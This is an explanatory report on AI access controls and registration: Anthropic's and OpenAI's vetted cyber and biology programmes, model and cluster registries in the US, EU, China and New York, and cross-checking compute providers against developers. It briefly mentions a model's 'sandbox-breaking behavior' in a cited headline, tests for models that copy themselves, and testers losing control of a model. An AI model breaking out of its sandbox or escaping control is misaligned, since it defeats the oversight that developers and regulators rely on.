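Fable's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits. An older model in Anthropic's Opus series answers the blocked requests instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Better classifiers mistakenly block fewer honest users, so fewer of them have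 to apply for special access and be vetted.

For cybersecurity, applicants go through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which since October 2026 has had three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
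| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Who reviews the application | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Suppose a hospital suspects a flaw in the server that holds its patient records. Its own security staff can confirm the flaw under Defense Access. If the hospital hires a testing firm to write an exploit and attack the whole network, the firm needs Red Team Access and a separate approval for working on a client's systems. An employee in the hospital's accounts department who asks Fable for the same exploit will get an answer from the older Opus model, subject to that model's own safeguards.

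#### What an applicant has to show

Everyone in the programme must prove their identity. Individuals show a photo ID and may have to take a selfie, and organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

Independent researchers face almost no other requirements. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as available to "vetted organizations", but the lowest tier of the cyber programme includes the model and is open to individuals. A person with a genuine passport and a convincing account of their research could therefore have it within a few days, with the safeguards relaxed for defensive work. Help Net Security reports that business customers can also use Mythos without joining the programme, through a product that scans code for flaws. The tasks a customer may carry out therefore matter more than whether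 they have access to Mythos.

Applicants for the two higher tiers must give evidence of their profession. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one public credential, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and supply a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company that tests its own systems must document its security programme, name its testing team and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

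This tests an applicant's purpose much better than a cloud company can. A start-up that says it wants 20,000 chips for a weather model may have only a plan to show, whereas a security firm leaves a public record of its work. That record cannot prove that the firm's next job is lawful, so Anthropic also relies on the applicant's word and on monitoring. By default, it requires everyone in the programme to let it retain their data.

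The programme also has to keep strangers out of approved accounts, since anyone who steals a tester's login gets the tester's privileges. Organisations applying for Defense Access must state that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the rules ban long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks on staff and the use of devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic can enforce some of these requirements itself. On its developer platform, for example, a group of users stays locked out until its settings meet the requirements, and if an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 people, all its groups lose access. For background checks, Anthropic relies on the organisation's statement.

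Approved firms have their own customers, who could use those firms to get around the checks. BIS's remote-access rule deals with a similar problem through paperwork, whereas Anthropic mostly denies those customers direct access to the model. A firm may use Claude to test a client's network if its own staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm may also build Claude into a defensive product if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers send their own prompts.

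OpenAI has a similar programme. It began in February 2026 with an automated identity check and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. On OpenAI's application form, a company applies on behalf of its team and has to explain how it plans to use the access. Since September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device. Those who do not are returned to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and lists Blue and Red among its tiers.

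The two largest programmes thus have much the same requirements, but someone Anthropic turns down can still apply to OpenAI. Egan and Heim foresaw this problem among cloud companies and wanted the companies to compare their customers.

### Vetted access for biology

Biology is where vetting API users could do most to fill a gap in the checks on computing power. Egan and Heim's scheme leaves out specialised models that need little compute, but a developer that offers such a model only through an API can still vet its users.

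The leading companies already restrict what their general models will say about biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with a service agreement. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use of the model. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, those with both medical and military uses, but the model still refuses to help with weapons. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers.

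Anthropic moved more slowly. In August 2026 Fable still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in these fields had to use the less capable Opus models. Anthropic was then working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled its first participants. By November organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval in one field does not carry over to another, so a certified network tester who asks about viruses still faces the biology safeguards.

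OpenAI's biology programme admits only institutions, while both companies' cyber programmes also admit individuals. One plausible reason is that a dangerous biological design has to be made in a laboratory before it can hurt anyone. A university can control who enters its laboratories and what they order, but an independent researcher cannot credibly promise the same controls.

People disagree about how much danger these restrictions prevent. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found examples where its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that this statement met some scepticism. The burden on researchers is easier to see, because they know when the model has refused to answer them.

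### Voluntary checks and what the government learns

OpenAI and Anthropic run these checks under their own terms of service. Anthropic gives "legal obligations" as one reason for verifying identities, but does not name a law. The US measures on computing power do not clearly require these checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal concerned infrastructure as a service, which does not clearly include access to a finished model.

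The November 2026 remote-access rule comes closer, if Holland & Knight are right that it covers intermediaries. If a developer rents chips in a Malaysian data centre and serves its model to a large Chinese company, the data centre's operator might have to ask the developer about that customer. The rule would not cover a French student or an American criminal using the same model.

A company can relax a voluntary check when it becomes expensive. Metz reports that Anthropic acknowledged in a report that its 30-day data policy posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Within six months, the company had found a way for customers to keep the data themselves. If the law required all developers to carry out checks, they would not have to fear losing customers to more lenient rivals, except those outside the law's reach.

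The US government, as well as the companies themselves, has restricted access to models. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic says it then restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

The government learns little about users from the routine checks. Anthropic shares identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners, unless valid legal process requires wider disclosure. The main exception is Specialized Access, where American officials help to review each organisation. OpenAI says it has also given one of its cyber models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute for testing. Officials learn from these tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, which is closer to the content of a model registry than to that of a customer file.

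Under Egan and Heim's scheme, cloud companies would tell officials about the customers who worried them most. In Anthropic's cyber programme, officials instead see applicants who are willing to have the government examine them. The programme's rules do not provide for telling officials about applicants whom Anthropic rejects, who may keep using the generally available models and apply again after seven days.

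## The case for registering models and clusters

Customer files mostly stay with the companies that collect them. Even if officials could read every file, they would learn customers' names, owners and stated plans, but not which models exist, how large they are or who is responsible for each. Supporters of registration think governments should collect this basic information before they try anything more ambitious.

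### The visibility argument

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued for registration four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI since 2018, Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and O'Reilly runs a technology publisher. Some people warned that the new models could help make biological weapons, while others dismissed this as hype. Governments had no good way to tell who was right, because they knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose. Even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building and testing.

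The three also argue on democratic grounds that company executives, who have a legal duty to their shareholders, should not decide alone how fast to release such a technology or what tests it needs first.

Registration is a modest remedy that other industries already accept. Companies, securities brokers, handlers of nuclear material and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens all have to register. As McKernon and colleagues point out, a company that registers has to name an agent who can receive legal papers on its behalf. Lawsuits against the company usually start with those papers. For the same reason, McKernon and colleagues would require every developer on a model registry to be a recognised legal entity. Officials would then know whom to contact or sue if a model caused harm.

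Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4 confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The government would not receive the model or the data itself. A developer that lied would face substantial penalties and at least lose its registration. Since they also want to make it illegal to offer or use an unregistered model, losing the registration would take the model off the market. This power would be close to revoking a licence, but the government could not use it against a developer that accurately described a dangerous model.

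Some supporters of registration expect almost everyone who registers to be harmless. They think the registry would still help law enforcement, because a developer that avoids such a small duty gives investigators a reason to look more closely. This works only if investigators learn of the developer some other way.

Governments know more than they did in 2023 because the leading companies publish test results and give some models to public institutes. But in the United States, companies still do this largely by choice. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes federal policy in late 2026 as mostly voluntary, with several bills for compulsory audits and testing still pending in Congress.

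### What a developer would file

McKernon and colleagues worked out this idea in detail in a 2024 proposal. Hadfield is one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it is not an independent endorsement.

A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data, about six times as many as any known model had used by then
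- at least 10^12 parameters (weights) active while the model runs
- at least 10^23 operations in training, if the model was trained mainly on data from a high-risk field or has been shown to make dangerous work in one easier.

The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks and the ability of an AI system to copy or improve itself. The last condition covers the small specialised models that Egan and Heim left out of their scheme for cloud companies. At full speed, 100 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about 12 days. A cloud company could not investigate every customer of that size, but with a registry it would not have to, because the developer knows what it has trained and must register it.

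However, the condition may be too broad for 2026. Many mid-sized general models can now help with hacking, and they would have to be registered if tests showed this. McKernon and colleagues wanted to avoid filling the registry with thousands of low-risk models, and they expected governments to keep adjusting the thresholds.

| Subject | What the developer files | What the proposal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
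| Company | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Owners, revenue and major customers, which a government could add |
| Size | Total parameters and the average number active in use, to within 10% | |
| Training compute | Total operations, including later fine-tuning, to within 10% | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data from a list | Sources and copyright status, at least at first |
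| Design | General type of architecture, number and types of layers | Details that would let a rival copy the model |
| Openness | Whether users can get the weights, data or code | |
| Hardware | Total speed of the clusters and the name of any cloud provider | Location |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | Any required standard, until better ones exist |
| Testing | Results of tests the developer has already run | Any test the developer must run |
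| After release | What the developer monitors and what makes it respond | Direct monitoring by the government |

Information about ownership and customers is optional in the registry, although these are the main subjects of a customer check. Officials would therefore learn a lot about a model but might not learn that a foreign group owned 60% of its developer.

Fear of leaks keeps other details off the registry, as well as locations. McKernon and colleagues noted that hackers based in China stole 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office in 2015. They also expected companies to fight any demand to disclose the sources of their training data, because disclosure could expose them to lawsuits. A less detailed entry is safer and easier to get through a legislature, but it gives officials less information.

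#### New versions of old models

Developers constantly adjust their models. By 2024, at least fifty models shared the name GPT-3. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a "family" of models and describe only its most capable members, rather than file a full entry for each model. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, training compute or data by 20%, or did markedly better on a test of a dangerous ability.

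Suppose the largest model in a family took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. If the next version takes 2.3 × 10^26, the developer reports only its name, but if it takes 2.5 × 10^26, the developer has to file all the details again. A developer might be tempted to put all its models into one family, so every member would have to meet the requirements that apply to the most capable one.

The weak point is that models can improve a great deal without more compute. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. Their proposal would require a new family after two years, but by then a developer could reach the same performance with about a sixth to an eighth of the compute. A developer that used the full amount could have a much more capable model and still report only a name. A test of dangerous abilities should catch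 such a model, but McKernon and colleagues said in 2024 that reliable tests did not yet exist.

### Making customers check their suppliers

Governments are often short of inspectors, so McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on the market to enforce registration. Businesses that use a model above the thresholds would have to confirm that its developer had registered it, or face fines.

A model registry would make customers check their AI supplier, the reverse of KYC checks on compute and API users. Proponents compare this with several existing duties on private companies to check the people they deal with, including the KYC rules in banking. American pharmacies must make sure that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug, and American employers must check that new staff may work in the country.

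The check would be quick. Each model would have a unique number in a public database, and the developer could display an official mark or a digital certificate. A phone maker that wanted to build an AI model into a handset, for example, would look up the number and ask the developer to guarantee in the contract that the model is registered or falls below the thresholds. A developer that had not registered a model above the thresholds would lose the sale, even if no official had noticed.

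The guarantee matters because customers usually cannot tell whether a model needs to be on the registry, since that depends on figures such as training compute, which developers often keep secret. A dentist who pays for a chatbot subscription cannot demand an answer the way a phone maker can. McKernon and colleagues accept that prosecuting individual users would waste public money and expect the ban to work best between businesses. They propose enforcing it starting 6 to 12 months after the registry opens, to give customers time to learn about it.

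Open-weight models are harder to fit into this system. If a foreign laboratory published a powerful model and ignored the registry, American companies could download it but would break the law by using it. The laboratory might not care, since it would earn nothing from free downloads anyway. The ban would then mainly affect users, who could not make the developer register.

The ban also does not affect a developer that keeps its model in-house and so does not have to file. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can cause harm before release, for example if someone steals it or testers lose control of it, and they think governments should eventually have information about development too.

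They also propose enforcing registration by fining developers a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed sum for each day without a valid entry. They prefer a percentage because a fixed fine that would ruin a university team might be negligible for a large company. EU data-protection law, one of the precedents they draw on, allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

### Why register clusters

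A registry that covers only finished models cannot warn the government in advance. A cluster exists before the model trained on it, often by months, and it is a physical object. McKernon and colleagues give this as one reason hardware has become a popular target for AI policy. Their other reason is that only a few places can produce frontier models, because these models need very large numbers of specialised chips.

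A cluster of that size is also hard to hide. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need around 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. The owner has to secure land, a grid connection and tens of thousands of chips from a few suppliers. A government that suspects an owner hasn't registered a cluster can check the register against electricity contracts or satellite images. It has no similar way to look for an unregistered model, which fits on a few hard drives.

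The total speed of a cluster also limits what its owner can train. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would need just under 12 days at full speed, or about a month at 40% of full speed, to train a model that takes 10^26 operations. Officials who knew the speed of every large cluster could estimate how many of these models a country might train in a year, and notice when a developer reported far less training than its clusters could do.

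But capacity is only an upper limit on how much computing a cluster can do. The owner of a registered cluster may be training a frontier model, running a chatbot for millions of people or renting the machines to hundreds of small companies. Electricity use is not enough to tell these uses apart, because all three can keep the chips busy. Officials have to ask the owner what the machines are doing, and an owner that rents them out has to ask its customers.

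McKernon and colleagues also mention proposals to register individual chips. The seller could file each chip's serial number and the buyer's name, and later owners could report any resale, as car owners do. Officials could then notice someone who bought chips in small lots at ten sites, each too small to count as a registrable cluster. They could also ask an owner to show that the chips were still there. But a chip register would have to cover millions of items, including many in universities and ordinary businesses, while a register of the largest clusters might have only a dozen or so owners.

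### The American reporting rule of 2024

In September 2024, after an executive order by President Biden, BIS proposed combining both kinds of registration. The proposal covered training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters above 10^20 operations a second.

BIS explained in the Federal Register why it wanted to count hardware as well as models. It was using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information to make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. BIS argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on powerful AI models, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy could do with similar ones. This purpose was narrower than the general visibility Hadfield and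 colleagues wanted, but it led to many of the same questions.

#### What counted as a cluster

A group of machines counted as one cluster only if a data-centre network of more than 300 gigabits a second connected them. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so a slow connection makes them much less useful for training. The speed requirement distinguishes clusters that could train a frontier model from large collections of unrelated servers.

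The connection could be indirect, so if hall A had a fast link to hall B, and B had one to C, all three formed a single cluster. Suppose a company had 60,000 H100s in each of two halls. A fast link between them would make one cluster of 120,000 chips, which the company would have to report, while a link of only 200 gigabits a second would leave two clusters of 60,000, both apparently below the limit. Biden's order had covered only machines in a single data centre. BIS dropped that condition, so an owner could not have avoided the rule by putting the two halls in different towns. It could still have chosen a slower link, though training would have suffered.

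BIS measured the theoretical maximum speed, so an idle cluster counted as much as a busy one. Owners also had to leave out sparsity, a technique that skips calculations with zeros and lets chip makers advertise higher speeds. But the text does not specify the bit length of the numbers used. An H100 does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the threshold could be 100,000 chips or about 50,000. The TPP measure in export controls avoids this ambiguity because it includes bit length.

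Each trigger covered some cases that the other missed. A company with 10,000 H100s would have been far below the cluster threshold, but it could still have reached 10^26 operations in about four months and would then have had to report the training run. A company with a cluster above the threshold would have had to report it even before training anything. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS planned a separate survey.

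#### The filing calendar

Notices would be due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each would list every training run and cluster above the thresholds that the company planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions about, among other things, the results of any tests of whether a model could do dangerous things, such as help people make biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.

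A company that had filed once but had nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row. McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly filing would put constant pressure on developers without producing much more useful information than the twice-yearly updates they proposed.

BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This is a trivial expense for a company that can pay for 100,000 chips.

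The duty applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. An American developer that rented a data centre in Norway would still have had to report the training run.

#### From survey to standing rule

BIS had already gathered some of this information without a new rule. In January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing powerful models or planning to. But BIS could survey only the companies it knew about, while the proposed rule would have required companies to identify themselves.

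Comments closed on 11 October 2024, a few weeks before the presidential election. Trump revoked Biden's order the following January. BIS does not seem to have issued a final rule, so the most detailed American plan for registering models and clusters was never tested in practice.

### Registers in the EU, China and New York

Several governments have since adopted their own filing requirements. They differ most in whether they register models, services or companies.

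| | What it registers | Who must file | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | Models | Developers above any of several thresholds | Before public release | Academic proposal |
| BIS rule of September 2024 | Training runs and clusters | US developers above 10^26 operations and owners of clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | Apparently never finalised |
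| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Models | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will | In force |
| China's filing rules | Services and their algorithms | Providers of services that can influence public opinion | Around the public launch | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Companies | Developers above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | Portal open, duty about to begin |

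#### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, they may have to do so while the model is still in training. They must include information showing that the model meets the condition, and they may argue that it is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported, and it must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

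This is a limited register of models, and its main purpose is to identify which developers have further duties. Developers of these models must test them with state-of-the-art methods and then assess and reduce the risks, as McKernon and colleagues explain. The Act therefore attaches substantive rules to registration, which Hadfield and colleagues wanted to avoid at the start. But this lets a European official who receives a notice demand action from the developer, whereas an American official under the 2024 rule could mainly have asked more questions.

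The notification duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore it. Developers that released their models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Because the Act concerns models on the EU market, a developer that keeps a model for its own staff may not have to notify the Commission.

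The Act also provides for a database of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers or schools use to make decisions about people. In an earlier review of AI registries, McKernon and colleagues describe this database as little more than a contact directory. It lists systems by use, so an entry gives little information about the size or abilities of the underlying model.

#### China

China announced the first national register of algorithms in 2021, initially for systems that recommend content, such as those in video apps. It later added services that generate text, images or sound. Under the original rules, a provider has ten days after launch to file its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and a self-assessment. The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the ability to mobilise people, regardless of how much compute their models took to train.

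McKernon and colleagues see China's register mainly as a way to keep algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims. Its coverage fits that purpose, since the provider of a small chatbot for the Chinese public has to file, while a laboratory can train a far more powerful model for internal research without filing under the rules on generative AI. In practice, regulators examine generative services before they open to the public, so the filing works much like a licence.

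The Chinese example shows that registration can operate at large scale. It gives less support to the claim that registration is a light measure, because the same procedure became a way to control what models may output.

#### New York

New York comes closest to what Hadfield and colleagues wanted, which was a named responsible party for each developer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state has opened a registration portal, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it by 1 January 2027. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will run the system, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

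The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A developer must file the statement and pay a share of the office's costs, but does not have to wait for approval. The statement lists the developer's names and addresses and three contacts for officials. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change or the developer transfers ownership of a frontier model.

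A privately held developer must also name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. American banks ask business customers only about owners with 25% or more. New York's registration therefore collects some of the same information as KYC checks, and asks private developers for more of it. For publicly traded developers the threshold is 50%, so many will have nobody to name.

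The revenue condition exempts a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales from registering, however powerful its model. The penalty for not filing is also small. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists it as $1,000 a day, in addition to any other penalty under the Act. That is $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company that has to file. A fine of 4% of turnover, as in EU data-protection law, would cost the same company $20 million.

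The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. A customer could use it to check a supplier but not a particular model, because the statement does not list models. The Act separately requires developers to publish a report on their own websites when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments.

Large developers must also send the office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. Officials may therefore learn about a model's dangers while only the company's staff are using it, which would not happen under the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed.

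## The case for using both, and how proposals have joined them

A register depends on what developers report about themselves. If a developer files nothing, or reports only half the compute it used, an official reading the register will see nothing wrong. The company that supplied the chips may hold records that contradict the developer, so several researchers and lawmakers have proposed combining the two instruments. Tax offices do something similar when they compare the wages an employer reports with the income its staff declare.

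Know-your-customer records are mostly about the customer, while registration records are mostly about the model. Both cover the amount of compute used in a training run, which two parties with different interests can each report.

### The provider as a check on the developer

Heim and colleagues made this argument in 2024. Governments relied heavily on what AI companies reported about themselves, and the companies had growing reasons to obscure their results. Neither the EU's AI Act nor President Biden's executive order on AI included a practical way to make spot checks or gather evidence. Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers fill this gap by protecting models from theft, keeping records of who used their machines, verifying customers' claims and cutting off those who broke the rules.

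Record keeping is mostly passive, because the provider stores bills and logs it would produce anyway. After an accident, investigators can use these records to find out who trained the model. Verification takes more work, because the provider has to compare a customer's claims with what the machines did. It also requires a claim to check, and a provider can catch a customer that failed to register a training run only if the law says which runs customers must register.

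The provider would keep most of the information and contact the government when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so officials would not receive a stream of data about honest customers. If a powerful unregistered model appeared, officials could also ask the few providers large enough to have trained it. Heim and colleagues compare this to a selective tax audit.

#### What a provider can verify

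A provider can use its billing records to estimate the most computing a customer could have used, then narrow that estimate with readings from the chips and the network. Heim and colleagues call this "compute accounting".

Finding out what the computing was for is harder. Training and inference leave different patterns in power use, memory traffic and communication between chips, and classifiers can learn to recognise them. Heim and colleagues cite a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads, on which classifiers told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They doubt that classifiers would do as well in a commercial cloud, because researchers ran most of these workloads on a narrow range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could get an innocent customer reported to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare their purpose first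 and having staff investigate doubtful cases.

A provider cannot tell which data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected area that could one day let a customer prove such a fact without revealing anything else, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated this for commercial use. A provider can therefore check the training compute in a register entry much better than the test results, though the test results may matter more to an official worried about what the model can do.

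### One developer, two records

A hypothetical American developer, Tarn, rents 40,000 H100s from a cloud company for 100 days. In this example, the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above 10^26 operations, and cloud companies to vet customers who rent enough chips for such a run.

The cloud company checks who Tarn is and who owns it. Before it switches on the chips, it asks for proof that Tarn has notified the government, a step that Heim and colleagues suggest. If Tarn has a receipt, the cloud company knows that Tarn has done so. The government has an entry for the planned model, and the cloud company has a file on Tarn's owners, whose details the register might not require.

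Suppose Tarn has no receipt and says it will train three smaller models, each below the threshold. The bill after 100 days shows 96 million chip-hours, enough for at most 3.4 × 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, Tarn would have performed about 1.4 × 10^26. That could be the training of one model that Tarn should have registered, or of three at about 4.6 × 10^25 each.

The cloud company looks at how the chips communicated. Three separate groups of about 13,000 chips would support Tarn's story, while constant traffic among all 40,000 for the whole period would suggest a single large run. If Tarn used all the chips for three consecutive periods of 33 days, it may have trained three models in turn, or it may have saved the weights after each period and continued training the same model. The cloud company can't tell which without seeing Tarn's data, but it can ask for an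 explanation and report the case if the explanation is poor.

The register can also expose gaps in the cloud company's records. Suppose Tarn registers a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations and names this cloud company as its only supplier. That conflicts with the company's records, which leave at least 1.6 × 10^26 operations that must have run somewhere else, perhaps on a cluster that Tarn owns and has not declared, or with a second provider that skipped its checks. Officials could not have learned of those machines from either record alone.

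#### Making the records match

The two records can be compared only if they fit together, and under some of the proposals already described they would not. The model registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues would include the name of the cloud provider, which helps. But developers would file just before public release, so a provider could not ask for a receipt when training began. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 would have worked better, because companies would have given notice of training runs up to six months ahead.

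The two systems also measure compute differently. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would count all the compute a customer uses, whereas a register covers the compute used to train each model. A customer whose total reached 10^26 operations might have no single model large enough to register, so a government that treated every mismatch as a violation would accuse many honest developers.

#### Providers that are also developers

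Tarn and its cloud company have different interests, but many leading developers are their own provider or depend on a close partner. Heim and colleagues cite Google, which trains on its own machines, as well as OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon. In these cases both parties profit from faster development, and Heim and colleagues think they have unusually strong incentives to agree on a false report. Within a single company, the same managers may control both records.

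They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, limits on the closest partnerships and perhaps licences for the providers themselves. They also mention a register of chip sales, which would still allow a cross-check because the chip maker is a third party with its own invoices. If Nvidia sold a company 200,000 chips and the company registered clusters containing 120,000, officials would know to ask about the other 80,000.

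This weakness affects many of the developers that governments care about most. The cross-check works best when a developer, such as a fast-growing start-up or a foreign laboratory, rents from an unrelated cloud company. For a company that trains in its own data centres, a register of clusters backed by chip sales records would be more useful than customer checks.

Heim and colleagues present their scheme as a conceptual model, and it has not been tried. Its influence on policy papers is also easy to overestimate, because the same people wrote several of them. Heim and Egan designed the 2023 vetting scheme and were lead authors on the 2024 paper. Heim also signed the earliest of the joint proposals below.

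### Five proposals with both instruments

*Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, proposed both instruments in 2023. The review had advised the British government on how to expand the country's computing power but contained little about controlling its use. The response's five signatories, who worked at three research centres and OpenAI, wanted developers to report very large training runs, starting with a voluntary trial. They also wanted compute providers to vet the handful of customers that used very large amounts of compute for AI. Providers might check these customers against blacklists and consider whether the computing could contribute to human rights abuses. The response listed the two measures separately and did not explain how officials would compare the results.

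Microsoft went further in May 2023. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), by the company's president, proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs. Companies would also have to know the customers who used these models, so the checks would cover API users as well as those who rent chips. The plan would suit Microsoft, which could easily afford a licence for its data centres, while smaller cloud companies might struggle to.

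The other three proposals came from people in public office.

| Proposal | Who vets whom | What developers or owners tell the government | Threshold | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and colleagues, 2023 | Compute providers vet their largest AI customers | Very large training runs, perhaps with a licence later | "Very high", with no figure | Advice to the UK government |
| Microsoft's blueprint, May 2023 | Companies vet the users of powerful models | Large training runs in advance, then an application for a licence | No fixed figure | Not adopted in US federal law |
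| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | IaaS providers identify foreign customers | Training runs, test results, and the location and power of clusters | 10^26 operations for models, 10^20 a second for clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Framework of Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, April 2024 | Sellers and renters of hardware vet large customers | Frontier models before training, then an application for a licence before release | 10^26 operations, for general models and those meant for certain dangerous fields | Led to a bill in December 2024, which lapsed |
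| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Operators of large clusters vet customers who could train a covered model | Safety plans and yearly statements of compliance | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |

#### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order contained both instruments but applied them to different groups. American developers had to report their own training runs under the Defense Production Act. Under the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions, cloud companies had to identify foreign customers and report those that trained a powerful model. The order left the Commerce Department to turn the cloud companies' duty into a rule, and the department published its IaaS proposal in January 2024.

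Few training runs would therefore have appeared in both records. The government would have had only the developer's report for an American start-up, and only the cloud company's report for a laboratory in Paris. Officials could have built a fairly broad list of large training runs, but they could rarely have checked a developer's report against a cloud company's.

Heim and colleagues proposed closing this gap by having providers vet American frontier developers too. They noted that the order required developers to report their training compute, security measures and test results without specifying how to verify them. It also did not explicitly require providers to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The government could restrict an account only after a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

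The order's register of clusters would have supported the rest of the scheme by showing officials which companies were large enough to need rules on vetting. Heim and colleagues thought the threshold of 10^20 operations a second was too high to catch every cluster that could train a frontier model, but useful for finding the main companies.

#### The senators' framework

The framework that Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published in April 2024 comes closest to the cross-check in the invented example. Under it, companies that sell or rent large amounts of AI hardware would vet their customers and report large purchases or heavy use to an oversight body. Developers would notify the same body before they started to train a frontier model. That body would hear about the same training run from both the hardware supplier and the developer, early enough to act.

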